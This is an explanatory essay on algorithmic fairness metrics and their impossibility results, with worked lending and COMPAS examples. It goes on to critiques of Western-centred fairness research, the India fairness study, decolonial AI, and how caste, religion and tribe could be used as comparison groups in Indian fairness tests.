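# Algorithmic fairness beyond Western definitions, and the part of affected communities in defining it

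## What fairness metrics measure and why someone must choose among them

Algorithmic fairness studies whether computer systems treat people justly when they sort, score or describe them. The field first focused on systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and it now also covers language and image models. Much of the practical work is testing. A tester picks some groups of people, takes a set of records about them, and applies a *fairness metric*, a formula that compares how the system treats the groups (or, less often, similar individuals). The groups, the records, the metric and a threshold for passing make up an *evaluation criterion*.

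Critics say that people in the United States and Europe made most of these choices and that the choices fit other societies poorly, as researchers who studied India argued in 2021. Many critics also say that the people affected by a system's decisions should help set the criterion. Evaluating either claim requires knowing what the standard metrics measure and why no one can choose among them using mathematics alone.

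### A lender's mistakes

Suppose a bank uses a system to approve or refuse loan applications by predicting which applicants would repay. Refusing someone who would have repaid can keep them from buying a house or starting a business, while approving someone who does not repay costs the bank money and may leave the borrower with a default on file.

Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Ŷ = 0 for a refusal, and G for the applicant's group. For each group a tester can then work out these rates:

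- the *base rate*, P(Y = 1), or p for short: the share of the group who would really repay
- the *true positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1): the share of repayers whom the system approves
- the *false negative rate*, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1): the share of repayers whom it refuses
- the *false positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0): the share of non-repayers whom it approves
- the *positive predictive value*, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1): the share of approved applicants who repay

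The vertical bar means "among those for whom". "Positive" refers only to the outcome the system predicts, which may be welcome, as in lending, or unwelcome. In tools that predict crime, a positive is a person who reoffends.

### The metrics in common use

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews on fairness in software engineering. All 45 described fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. The metrics they mentioned most often included those below.

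A system satisfies *demographic parity* when it approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Whether anyone repays plays no part in the formula. The *four-fifths threshold* is a looser version, which a system passes when

(lower approval rate) ÷ (higher approval rate) ≥ 0.8

The four-fifths threshold comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 and that remain in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The guidelines leave more room for judgment than the formula does. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer whose selection rates fall below the threshold can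 defend a hiring test by showing that it is valid for the job.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two metrics that do bring repayment in. *Equal opportunity* holds when repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Equalised odds* adds the same condition for non-repayers, so that both the true positive rates and the false positive rates match:

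P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Predictive parity* turns the condition around. It starts from the people whom the system approved and compares how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

### One system, several verdicts

Group A has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 would repay. Group B also has 1,000, of whom 300 would repay. The system approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups.

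| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 480 | 240 |
| Repayers refused | 120 | 60 |
| Non-repayers approved | 80 | 140 |
| Non-repayers refused | 320 | 560 |
| All approved | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) |
| Share of approved who repay | 86% | 63% |

Equalised odds holds exactly, which means equal opportunity does too. Applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of approval in either group. Demographic parity fails because the approval rates are 56% for group A and 38% for group B, a ratio of 0.68, below the four-fifths threshold. Predictive parity also fails, because 14% of approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 37% in group B. Depending on the metric, an auditor could truthfully report that the system is fair, that it disadvantages group B, or that it is too lenient with group B.

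The gap in approvals follows from the base rates. A group's approval rate is p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate), so when both groups share the same two rates, the difference between their approval rates is

(0.6 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18

It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the system approves repayers and non-repayers equally often, in which case its decisions don't predict repayment.

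The bank could raise the ratio to four-fifths in two ways, but both would break equalised odds. It could leave group A's approvals unchanged and approve 448 people in group B, 68 more than now. Only 60 of the 620 people it refused in group B would repay, so if it chose the extra 68 at random from those refusals, about 7 would repay. Or it could approve 85 fewer people in group A, which would give no additional loans to group B.

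Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity based on results like these. First, a bank can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They note that this may happen without ill will, when the bank has few records of one group to learn from. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor. In this example, a system that approved every repayer and nobody else would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.5, which is further from parity than the flawed system it replaced. Hardt and colleagues think such a system can hardly be called discriminatory, because it matches what actually happens. That argument is strong unless injustice contributed to the difference in repayment, which would make it much weaker.

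### Why the metrics conflict

No cleverer system could escape the clash between equalised odds and predictive parity in the example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that takes only a few lines to derive. In a group of N applicants,

approved repayers = N × p × (1 − FNR)

approved non-repayers = N × (1 − p) × FPR

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of repayers among the approved, so the approved non-repayers divided by the approved repayers must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Put the two lines above into that fraction and rearrange:

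FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, the right-hand side of the identity differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too. Suppose the bank wanted group B's approved borrowers to repay as reliably as group A's, while still approving 80% of group B's repayers. It could then approve only 5.7% of group B's non-repayers, compared with 20% of group A's. The bank would need a more accurate predictor for group B than it has, and the approval ratio would fall to 0.5.

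The conflict need not arise if the system never approves a non-repayer, because PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates. The conflict also shrinks as base rates converge. If the base rates are 50% and 48%, both groups have group A's predictive value, and the system approves 80% of repayers in each, the false positive rates are 13.3% and 12.3%, a gap that would concern few auditors.

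In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Scores should be *calibrated* within each group, so that about 70% of the people in that group who score 0.7 have the outcome. The average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

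The reason is arithmetic. In a group where a share p repay (the base rate), repayers have an average score of y and non-repayers an average score of x. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y). If x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to all three conditions only when the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers any method of scoring, including a human official's judgement.

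The theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that each side was right about its own metric. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so at any cut-off where predictive parity held, the two groups' error rates had to differ.

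The difference can still do harm. Chouldechova showed that if a court gives high-risk defendants longer sentences, the average gap in sentence between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time is one year and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants, those who never reoffend would serve 2.4 months more on average than their white counterparts.

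### Comparing people with a counterfactual self

The metrics so far need only a table of groups, decisions and outcomes. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, needs a theory of what causes what. The idea is that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. With X for the recorded features, the formula is

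P(Ŷ[G←g] = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ[G←g′] = y | X = x, G = g)

for every possible decision y and every other group g′. The expression Ŷ[G←g′] stands for the decision the system would make if the person's group were g′. To calculate it, a tester infers the person's hidden background factors from the record, changes the group in the causal model, lets that change run through everything the group affects, and then looks at the decision again. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a way to score a system that falls short, by the fraction of people whose decision would flip.

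Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show why the causal story matters. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by car colour and leaves race out of its formula, which looks like the obvious way to be fair, it overcharges members of that race. The red car acts as a *proxy*, a recorded feature that stands in for something else. In a simple linear model, adding race to the calculation corrects the prices because it lets the insurer separate aggressive drivers from people who merely like red.

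Kusner and colleagues also disagree with Hardt and colleagues about the perfect predictor. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of group B, who then lack wages and default on their loans. A system that perfectly predicted who would actually default would satisfy equalised odds, but it would fail counterfactual fairness because group membership helped to cause the defaults. Kusner and colleagues would have the lender predict only the part of repayment that group membership does not cause. The groups do not differ on that target, so the other metrics need not conflict.

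Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that records alone cannot confirm. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that for any predictor with equal approval rates, a sceptic can construct a causal story that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a problem with an earlier step, the choice of which imagined worlds to compare. Whether an applicant would have grown up in the same street and gone to the same school if they had been of another race depends on what one thinks race is in that society. Counterfactual fairness therefore depends on local context more openly than the other metrics do.

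### Testing models that write

Testers can use the formulas above on a language model that ranks job applicants. A model that answers questions or writes stories doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so testers instead use a *stereotype benchmark*, a fixed set of items that show which traits the model associates with which groups.

Some benchmarks consist of paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women are bad at maths" and "Men are bad at maths". The tester counts how often the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more probable. A score near 50% means the model doesn't consistently favour either kind of sentence. Other benchmarks use ambiguous questions. For example, a short passage describes a man and a woman leaving an interview for an engineering job, and the tester asks the model who failed the maths test. The passage gives no clue, so the right answer is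 that nobody can tell, and the tester counts how often the model names the woman. A low score shows only that the model avoided the stereotypes that the benchmark's writers chose to test.

### Five choices in any fairness test

Someone has to choose which groups to compare. The choice matters because a system can pass a fairness test for every chosen group and still fail badly for one that was left out. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should keep records by sex and for Blacks, American Indians, Asians, Hispanics and whites, which are the categories used in American official statistics. Researchers who test credit systems often use a German dataset of 1,000 people. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts usually compare the people in this dataset by age, gender and whether they are foreign workers.

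The next choice is which *records and labels* to use, and every formula except demographic parity and the four-fifths threshold depends heavily on them. Kusner and colleagues give the case of a city that predicts crime from arrests. Police arrest more people in the neighbourhoods they patrol more, and a resident with no arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. The base rates in the identity above come from such labels. If the records exaggerate the difference between two groups, part of the conflict between metrics is an artefact of the records, and a system can satisfy equalised odds when measured against them but still treat people unequally.

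Someone must also choose an *idea of fairness*. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the theorems support this, because they prove that ideas of fairness conflict but don't establish which should take priority. The choice depends partly on context. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring or admissions but finds them hard to justify for predictions of crime. None of the group metrics measures how a decision is made, though 19 of the 45 reviews that Valença and de Souza Santos studied also tie fairness to an impartial and respectful process.

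Someone must set a *threshold* for how much inequality is tolerable. Luo and colleagues find no unified standard, but report that testers commonly count a ratio above 0.8 as fair under the law. The legal basis for that number is now in doubt. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on *disparate impact*, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, unconstitutional, saying they pressed employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims intact. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal hiring, has since removed the 1978 guidelines from its own regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw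 decades-old hiring guidelines.

Lending rules have changed in the same way. In April 2026 the CFPB, the federal consumer bureau, removed the "effects test" from its equal credit regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The bureau had received some 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued in October. So a tester who still uses 0.8 has to justify it on grounds other than American federal policy.

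At present, Luo and colleagues write, AI experts or regulators choose the metric, with few clear guidelines. They often take whichever one the law or their organisation already favours and apply it to every group alike. People without AI training can also build criteria, as 18 of them did in that study. The choice can favour one party over another. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, who acts on the system's output, while equal error rates may matter more to the applicants. In the loan example, a bank choosing the metric would have good reason to look at the 86% and the 63%, while the 60 people in group B who were refused loans they would have repaid might look at error rates instead.

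## What it means to call these definitions Western-centred

Critics who call algorithmic fairness Western-centred usually make several claims at once. At least four are worth separating, because each could be true without the others and needs different evidence.

| Claim | Content | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People in North America and Western Europe devised the metrics, drawing on their own laws and philosophy | A history of the ideas and a count of who writes the research |
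| Coverage | Researchers study mostly people and records from those regions | A count of participants, datasets and languages |
| Fit | The tests give wrong answers in other societies | Systems that pass a test and still treat people there unfairly, or fail it while treating them fairly |
| Value | The metrics express one moral outlook | An analysis of what the metrics assume, and studies of what people elsewhere consider fair |

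"Western" is a loose word too. Much of the evidence that critics cite concerns the United States alone.

### Where the metrics came from

The easiest claim to establish is that these definitions originated in the West. Early research on algorithmic fairness dealt largely with American policing, predictions of reoffending, housing, loans and education. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers relied on the US Civil Rights Acts and the Fair Housing Act, often without saying so, and used legal terms such as "disparate impact" to name statistical properties. Attempts to turn US anti-discrimination law into statistics go back to the late 1960s. The paper also connects the metrics with John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles people would choose for a society without knowing their own place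 in it, and with insurers' practice of sorting people into classes of risk.

Much of the research still comes from the United States. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all published since 2015. The first author worked in the United States in 48.7% of them, and in 58.3% of those on general fairness, the area that supplies definitions and methods to the others. Chinese first authors wrote 17.2% of the papers on language models but only 1.3% of those on general fairness. Shrestha and colleagues warn that the true gap may be smaller, because the databases they searched were mainly in English and based in richer countries, but they doubt that it would reverse. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also found research concentrated in the Global North. Fairness research may not be unusual in this respect, since *NLP needs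 Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) found more continents represented among leading language technology researchers in fairness-related fields than in other fields.

None of this shows that the metrics work badly elsewhere. Chouldechova's identity holds for any two groups with different base rates in any country, and a lender in Nairobi can use the same formula as a lender in Chicago to count the repayers it refused. A local origin doesn't guarantee a good fit either, since a test written in Delhi could work badly for most Indians if its author forgot about caste. But a metric's origin is a reason to check how well it fits other places, because people who devise a test tend to try it on the cases they know.

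### Whom researchers study

The best-known evidence on which populations the research covers comes from *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label psychologists coined in 2010 for the unusual populations on which most of their findings rested. FAccT is the field's main conference. Septiandri and colleagues reviewed its 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded abstracts, tutorials, papers with no data on people, and papers that did not make clear how many people they studied or from which country.

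That left 128 papers. Of these, 108 (84%) had participants only from Western countries, and 63% only from the United States. Nine had only non-Western participants, and 11 had both. By the same method, 76% of papers at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, had only Western participants. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) gives a much lower figure, 37%, for ICWSM, a conference on social media, so computing research does not have to rely this heavily on Western participants.

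The exclusions probably raise the FAccT figure somewhat. Some face datasets contain people from many countries but don't record which countries, so the count excludes papers that used them.

The number of participants is much less reliable than the number of papers. Septiandri and colleagues report that 93.6% of nearly 18 million participants were American, but they counted the people in a dataset again each time another paper used it. Thirteen papers used the German credit dataset, for example, so its 1,000 people became 13,000 participants. Adult, a set of American income records, appeared in 23 papers, and the COMPAS data from Florida in 21. They did this deliberately, to show how heavily the field relies on a few overused datasets, but the total greatly overstates how many different people researchers have studied.

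The 84% figure is more reliable because it counts each paper only once, but it also reflects the reuse of data. Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets. Researchers who ran their own interviews or surveys had slightly less Western samples, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The definition of "Western" can also be challenged. Septiandri and colleagues took it from Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who divided the world into civilisations by religion, language and history and expected them to clash. Under their version of his scheme, every EU member is Western, while Turkey, Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina are not. A study of Chileans therefore makes the conference look more diverse than a study of Portuguese people would, but this difference has little to do with whether an American fairness test would suit either country.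 Septiandri and colleagues themselves call the scheme an oversimplification.

About 81 of the 108 exclusively Western papers studied only Americans and would count as Western under any definition, so the result depends less on Huntington's definition of the West than it might seem. The safest conclusion is that fairness research in those years was centred on the United States.

More recent counts measure different things but mostly show the same pattern. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled 44 datasets for fairness research, nearly 60% of them from the United States. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers, published up to the end of 2024, that tested language models for bias in languages other than English. Chinese was the most common language, with 30 of the 376 tests, but 64% of the tests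 were in Indo-European languages. Hausa and Javanese, among the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, had none. Research on the Global South is uneven too. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) acknowledges that much of it concerns India and its neighbours.

### Do the tests fail elsewhere?

The standard tests might still work on a population that nobody has studied. Shrestha and colleagues concede that their data do not directly show that methods generalise badly, but they point to their earlier work in Nepal, where language models showed forms of bias that tests developed elsewhere did not fully capture.

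An experiment on the standard datasets also gives indirect but concrete reason to doubt that a good result on American records will carry over to other countries. Simson and colleagues tested seven methods for making a system fairer on 136 combinations of a dataset and a sensitive attribute such as sex or age, training 5,440 models in all. The ranking of the methods changed from one combination to the next, and none was consistently best. One property that mattered for every method was how well the other columns predicted the sensitive attribute, which could easily differ between countries. In India, for example, a surname often reveals a person's caste. The experiment tested methods for improving fairness, not the fairness metrics themselves.

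The most influential argument about fit comes from the 2021 study of India. Sambasivan and colleagues, all then at Google Research, interviewed 36 experts for an hour each. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, six worked in law and public policy, and the others included sociologists, development economists and a journalist. All had spent between 10 and 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 lived in India. The researchers also used news reports, policy documents and community media to examine automated systems that Indian authorities and companies had introduced since 2009, the year Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, began.

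The first of their three findings is that data and models misrepresent Indian society. Half the population had no internet access, so records leave out or misdescribe many people, and models fit middle-class men best. The groups at risk also differ from those in the West, and caste and religion are central to defining them.

The second concerns the systems' developers, whom respondents accused of double standards. Both foreign and Indian developers treated Indians as test subjects and gave them little chance to complain. In the cities of Panchkula and Nagpur, sanitation workers, many of them Dalits (the people ranked lowest in the caste order), had to wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet because they feared the camera. A ride-hailing driver refused a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically, and the passenger had no way to report it.

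The third is what the study calls "unquestioning AI aspiration". Officials, the press and much of the public saw AI as progress and adopted it early in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Respondents said that journalists covered app launches and investments more than harms, and that outsiders often could not obtain even a system's outputs, let alone its data.

In the United States, researchers showed that facial recognition made more mistakes on some groups, and bans and moratoria followed. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that this research had an effect because the country already had decades of research on the relevant groups, public data, companies that responded to complaints, politicians who followed technology, and an active press. Delhi's police used a facial recognition service with a reputation for very low accuracy, but far fewer of these conditions existed there, so even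 a correct fairness test might not have changed policy.

Sambasivan and colleagues propose a programme with three parts. *Recontextualising* means reworking a fairness test's groups, proxies, data and values for Indian society. *Empowering* means letting oppressed communities help identify problems, state what fairness requires and design systems. *Enabling* means building up the journalists, courts, campaigners and researchers who can act on a test's results. They think the first part would achieve little without the other two.

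The study has clear limits as evidence. It interviewed experts who work with marginalised communities, not members of those communities. The interviews were in English, which the respondents preferred but which, according to the study, only 10% of Indians understand. Three of its authors are Indian and two are white, and they state that all of them are privileged by class, caste or both. The interviews are good evidence that experienced observers see serious problems and can explain how they arise, but they can't show how often a standard fairness test gives the wrong answer.

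### Do the metrics share one moral outlook?

In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of the claim about values. They argue that fairness testers check whether a system meets Western ideals and then present the result as universal. They say testers often treat a majority group's results as the standard and everyone else's as a shortfall. They also describe a possible conflict between a test that requires complete openness about how a system works and a community that owns certain knowledge and does not disclose it to outsiders. Their position paper supports the claim with argument and examples, not with measurements of what people believe.

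Calling these definitions Western-centred is too strong if it means that all the metrics express the same values. The metrics contradict one another, and their inventors disagree about matters as basic as whether a perfect predictor can discriminate. Some of the metrics also suit non-Western institutions rather well. India reserves a share of public posts and university places for disadvantaged groups. If each group's reserved share equals its share of the applicants and each group fills exactly its share, every group has the same selection rate, which is demographic parity. Such quotas are legal and common in India, while the US Supreme Court has struck down various quotas, so in this respect the American formula is closer to Indian practice than to American law.

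A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. The common metrics all define fairness by how a system's decisions or errors are distributed among people. Sambasivan and colleagues contrast this with restorative justice, which aims to repair harm, and note that contemporary Aboriginal leaders in Australia speak of reconciliation more than of fairness. None of the formulas contains a term for past wrongs, although counterfactual fairness can account for some of their effects. How far people's ideas of fairness differ between societies is a separate empirical question.

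### The decolonial argument

Some critics think the problem began long before anyone wrote a fairness metric. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, start from *coloniality*, a term for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Under that rule, a centre made the laws and decided what counted as knowledge, while the territories it governed supplied labour, materials and subjects for experiments. Mohamed and colleagues see similar relations in AI and divide them into three kinds.

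*Algorithmic oppression* is the use of automated systems to extend the existing subordination of a group. *Algorithmic exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. For example, companies pay low wages for data labelling in countries with weak labour laws, and test early versions of software where few rules prevent it. *Algorithmic dispossession* occurs when policy concentrates power or assets among a few. Mohamed and colleagues cite the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they felt it did not reflect their concerns.

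The argument is strongest on timing, because a fairness test usually starts when a system already exists and has a purpose. By then somebody has chosen the problem, hired the labellers, picked the places for early trials and settled which country's rules apply. If the countries and firms that inherited colonial advantages make those choices, equal error rates will leave most of the injustice in place. No group metric could show that a labeller was underpaid, or that a company tested its product on people whose government could not object. A system might even spread more easily because it passed a properly run test.

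Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, applies a similar argument to companies, which in her account now do much of what colonial governments once did. The companies decide what Africa's problems are and then sell the solutions. She adds that imported products crowd out local ones, citing an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses. She criticises the business model of the largest technology companies, not AI itself or even AI made in the West, and she praises a system that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to detect disease in cassava plants.

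Her clearest example of poor transfer comes from medicine. Mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries, but a 2019 review that she cites found them ineffective in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available, so physical examination works better for them. A claim about fit needs evidence like this, which compares outcomes and explains the difference. Fairness metrics still lack an equally direct comparison.

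The example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, is weaker. Mohamed and colleagues say the firm tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. But the firm had already worked on the 2016 US presidential election before Kenya's election, so only the Nigerian work could have been a test for the US campaign.

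### Objections and replies

One objection is that "the West against the rest" is too crude a division. Gamboa and colleagues found that researchers in Sweden and South Korea did not think the American category of race suited their societies, and merged it with ethnicity and nationality. In that case, the divide was between the United States and other countries, including a Western one. Mohamed and colleagues also warn against reducing people's lives to pairs such as North and South, and two of their own cases are from rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed a child-welfare prediction tool at Māori families, and the data company Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval.

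A related objection is that local elites also build and promote harmful systems, so choosing the metric in Delhi or Nairobi instead of California may do little for the most disadvantaged people. Respondents in the India study described the country's AI engineers as largely men of privileged class and caste, and directed much of their criticism at the Indian state. Birhane gives African examples. Kenya planned a biometric identity scheme that required documents which some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to obtain, and at a technology conference in Tangier in 2019, enthusiastic ministers, diplomats and companies drowned out the few people who raised possible harms.

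Mollema (2024) replies to both objections in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* by treating the global South as more than a region. In this view, oppressed "Souths" exist inside rich countries, and elites who dominate poorer countries belong to the "North". Sambasivan and colleagues make a compatible point about India, where the anti-caste leaders B. R. Ambedkar and Periyar held that colonialism predated British rule.

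The reply works, but once "South" means oppressed people anywhere, a count of countries no longer measures who is missing. More than half of the defendants in the American COMPAS data that Chouldechova studied were Black. Septiandri and colleagues would count these Black defendants as Western, while Mollema could well count them as part of the South. "Western" also no longer describes the problem, which becomes that the people who build and judge systems are too far removed from the people who live with the results. This is close to how Sambasivan and colleagues put their own thesis.

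The most direct objection concerning the metrics is that they may work perfectly well outside the West once someone changes the groups. G in the formulas can stand for caste as easily as for race. Gamboa and colleagues describe many adaptations of this kind in tests of language models. Researchers have added caste, disease and family structure to the list of biases, and replaced sports such as rugby with ones that local people follow. The French version of a well-known American benchmark combines translated sentences with new ones from French contributors.

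Tests that use paired sentences sometimes need a different method as well. In French, changing a woman to a man can alter the endings of several other words, so the two sentences are no longer nearly identical. Finnish has gender-neutral pronouns, so sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical in translation. Researchers have found ways around both problems, but it is often hard to tell how carefully they adapted the rest of a benchmark. Gamboa and colleagues found that about half of the 124 benchmarks involved local people but had no record of which cultural problems came up. In another 11%, they found no sign of attention to culture.

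Sambasivan and colleagues had already replied to this objection in *Non-portability of Algorithmic Fairness in India* (2020), a shorter paper on the same interviews. They argue that merely translating technical fairness work to Indian groups may be "window dressing". One practical obstacle is that testers often infer a person's group from a name, but India has no large, readily available dataset of names like those US agencies publish. Local data can also be unrepresentative. For example, police stations in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service that had retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied.

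The metrics for yes-or-no decisions suit an American college that picks students from a pool of applicants, but they fit Indian university admissions less well. In India, joint procedures allocate places on hundreds of programmes at once, using test scores, each student's ranked preferences and several quotas. Whether one applicant gets a place therefore depends on where many others prefer to go. A tester could still compare admission rates by caste, but those rates would not show whether students got a programme they wanted. Economists study such systems with matching theory, a different branch of mathematics.

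These examples show that changing the groups is sometimes not enough, but not that it usually fails. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to take a system that passes a standard test with Indian groups in place of American ones and examine how it treats the people it is used on. Neither version of the India study did this.

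## Which groups are compared: caste, religion, tribe and the signs that stand for them

Anyone running a fairness test in India has to choose which of thousands of castes to compare, find out who belongs to each, and account for religion, tribe and language, which all overlap with caste.

### Caste, Dalits and Adivasis

*Caste* is a ranked social identity that people in much of South Asia inherit at birth. People traditionally marry within their caste, and many castes have a hereditary occupation. The system began in Hinduism, but many Indians of other religions have a caste too. Hindu tradition recognises four broad ranks, called *varnas*: Brahmins at the top, then Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. Each varna contains many smaller communities, called *jatis*, which are also ranked. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 3,000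 castes and subcastes and notes that most Indians identify strongly with theirs.

*Dalits* are outside the four varnas and rank below them. Other castes long treated them as untouchable and left them work seen as polluting, such as cleaning latrines. *Adivasis* belong to India's indigenous tribes, which are outside the caste system.

Indian law groups people into broader categories. Most Dalits belong to the Scheduled Castes and most Adivasis to the Scheduled Tribes. The Other Backward Classes are a large set of middle castes that remain disadvantaged, and everyone else counts as General. Governments use these categories to allocate quotas, known as reservations.

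The sizes of these groups are uncertain. Sambasivan and colleagues put Dalits at 17% of the population and the Other Backward Classes at 40%. Seth and colleagues give 25% for the Scheduled Castes, in which they include some Shudra communities, and 35% for the Other Backward Classes. A system that gave Dalits 20% of some benefit would give them more than their share of the population by the 17% figure and less by the 25% figure.

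### When a category belongs in a test

Sambasivan and colleagues used their interviews, earlier research and official statistics to draw up a table of categories that matter for fairness in India. For each category, they listed the harms its members suffer in society, the signs that reveal membership, and the ways technology can add to the harm. These headings suggest that a category belongs in a fairness test if society treats some of its members worse and the system can pick up their membership, or its consequences, from the data. The table below condenses theirs.

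| Category | Share of population | Signs that can reveal it | Example of harm from technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | 17% Dalit, 8% Adivasi, 40% Other Backward Classes | Surname, skin tone, occupation, neighbourhood, language | Less accurate facial recognition |
| Religion | 80% Hindu, 14% Muslim, 6% others | Name, neighbourhood, spending, work, language, clothing | Unfavourable inferences from lifestyle or location |
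| Gender | 48.5% female | Name, type of work, distance travelled from home | Lower credit scores |
| Class | 30% below the poverty line | Language, literacy, type of phone, rural or urban home | Models that fit middle-class users best |
| Ethnicity | 4% from the North-East | Skin tone, facial features, mother tongue, home state | Wrong inferences about migrant workers |
| Disability | At least 5–8% | Speech, movement, use of assistive devices | Systems that assume everyone looks and speaks alike |
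| Gender identity and sexual orientation | No official data | Declared gender, name | Facial recognition that "outs" people |

An American tester would recognise several of these signs, but they work differently in India, where a surname such as Banerjee or Khan can reveal caste or religion. So can an occupation such as butchery or "manual scavenging", the removal of human waste by hand. Spending on beef or pork can also indicate religion or caste, so a lender analysing card payments could sort applicants by religion without asking about it.

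Other signs are unreliable even within India. One computer scientist told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but in a village marks its owner as the richest person there. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of intersex and transgender people, may share one home, and a model designed for family households may classify theirs as fraudulent or miss it.

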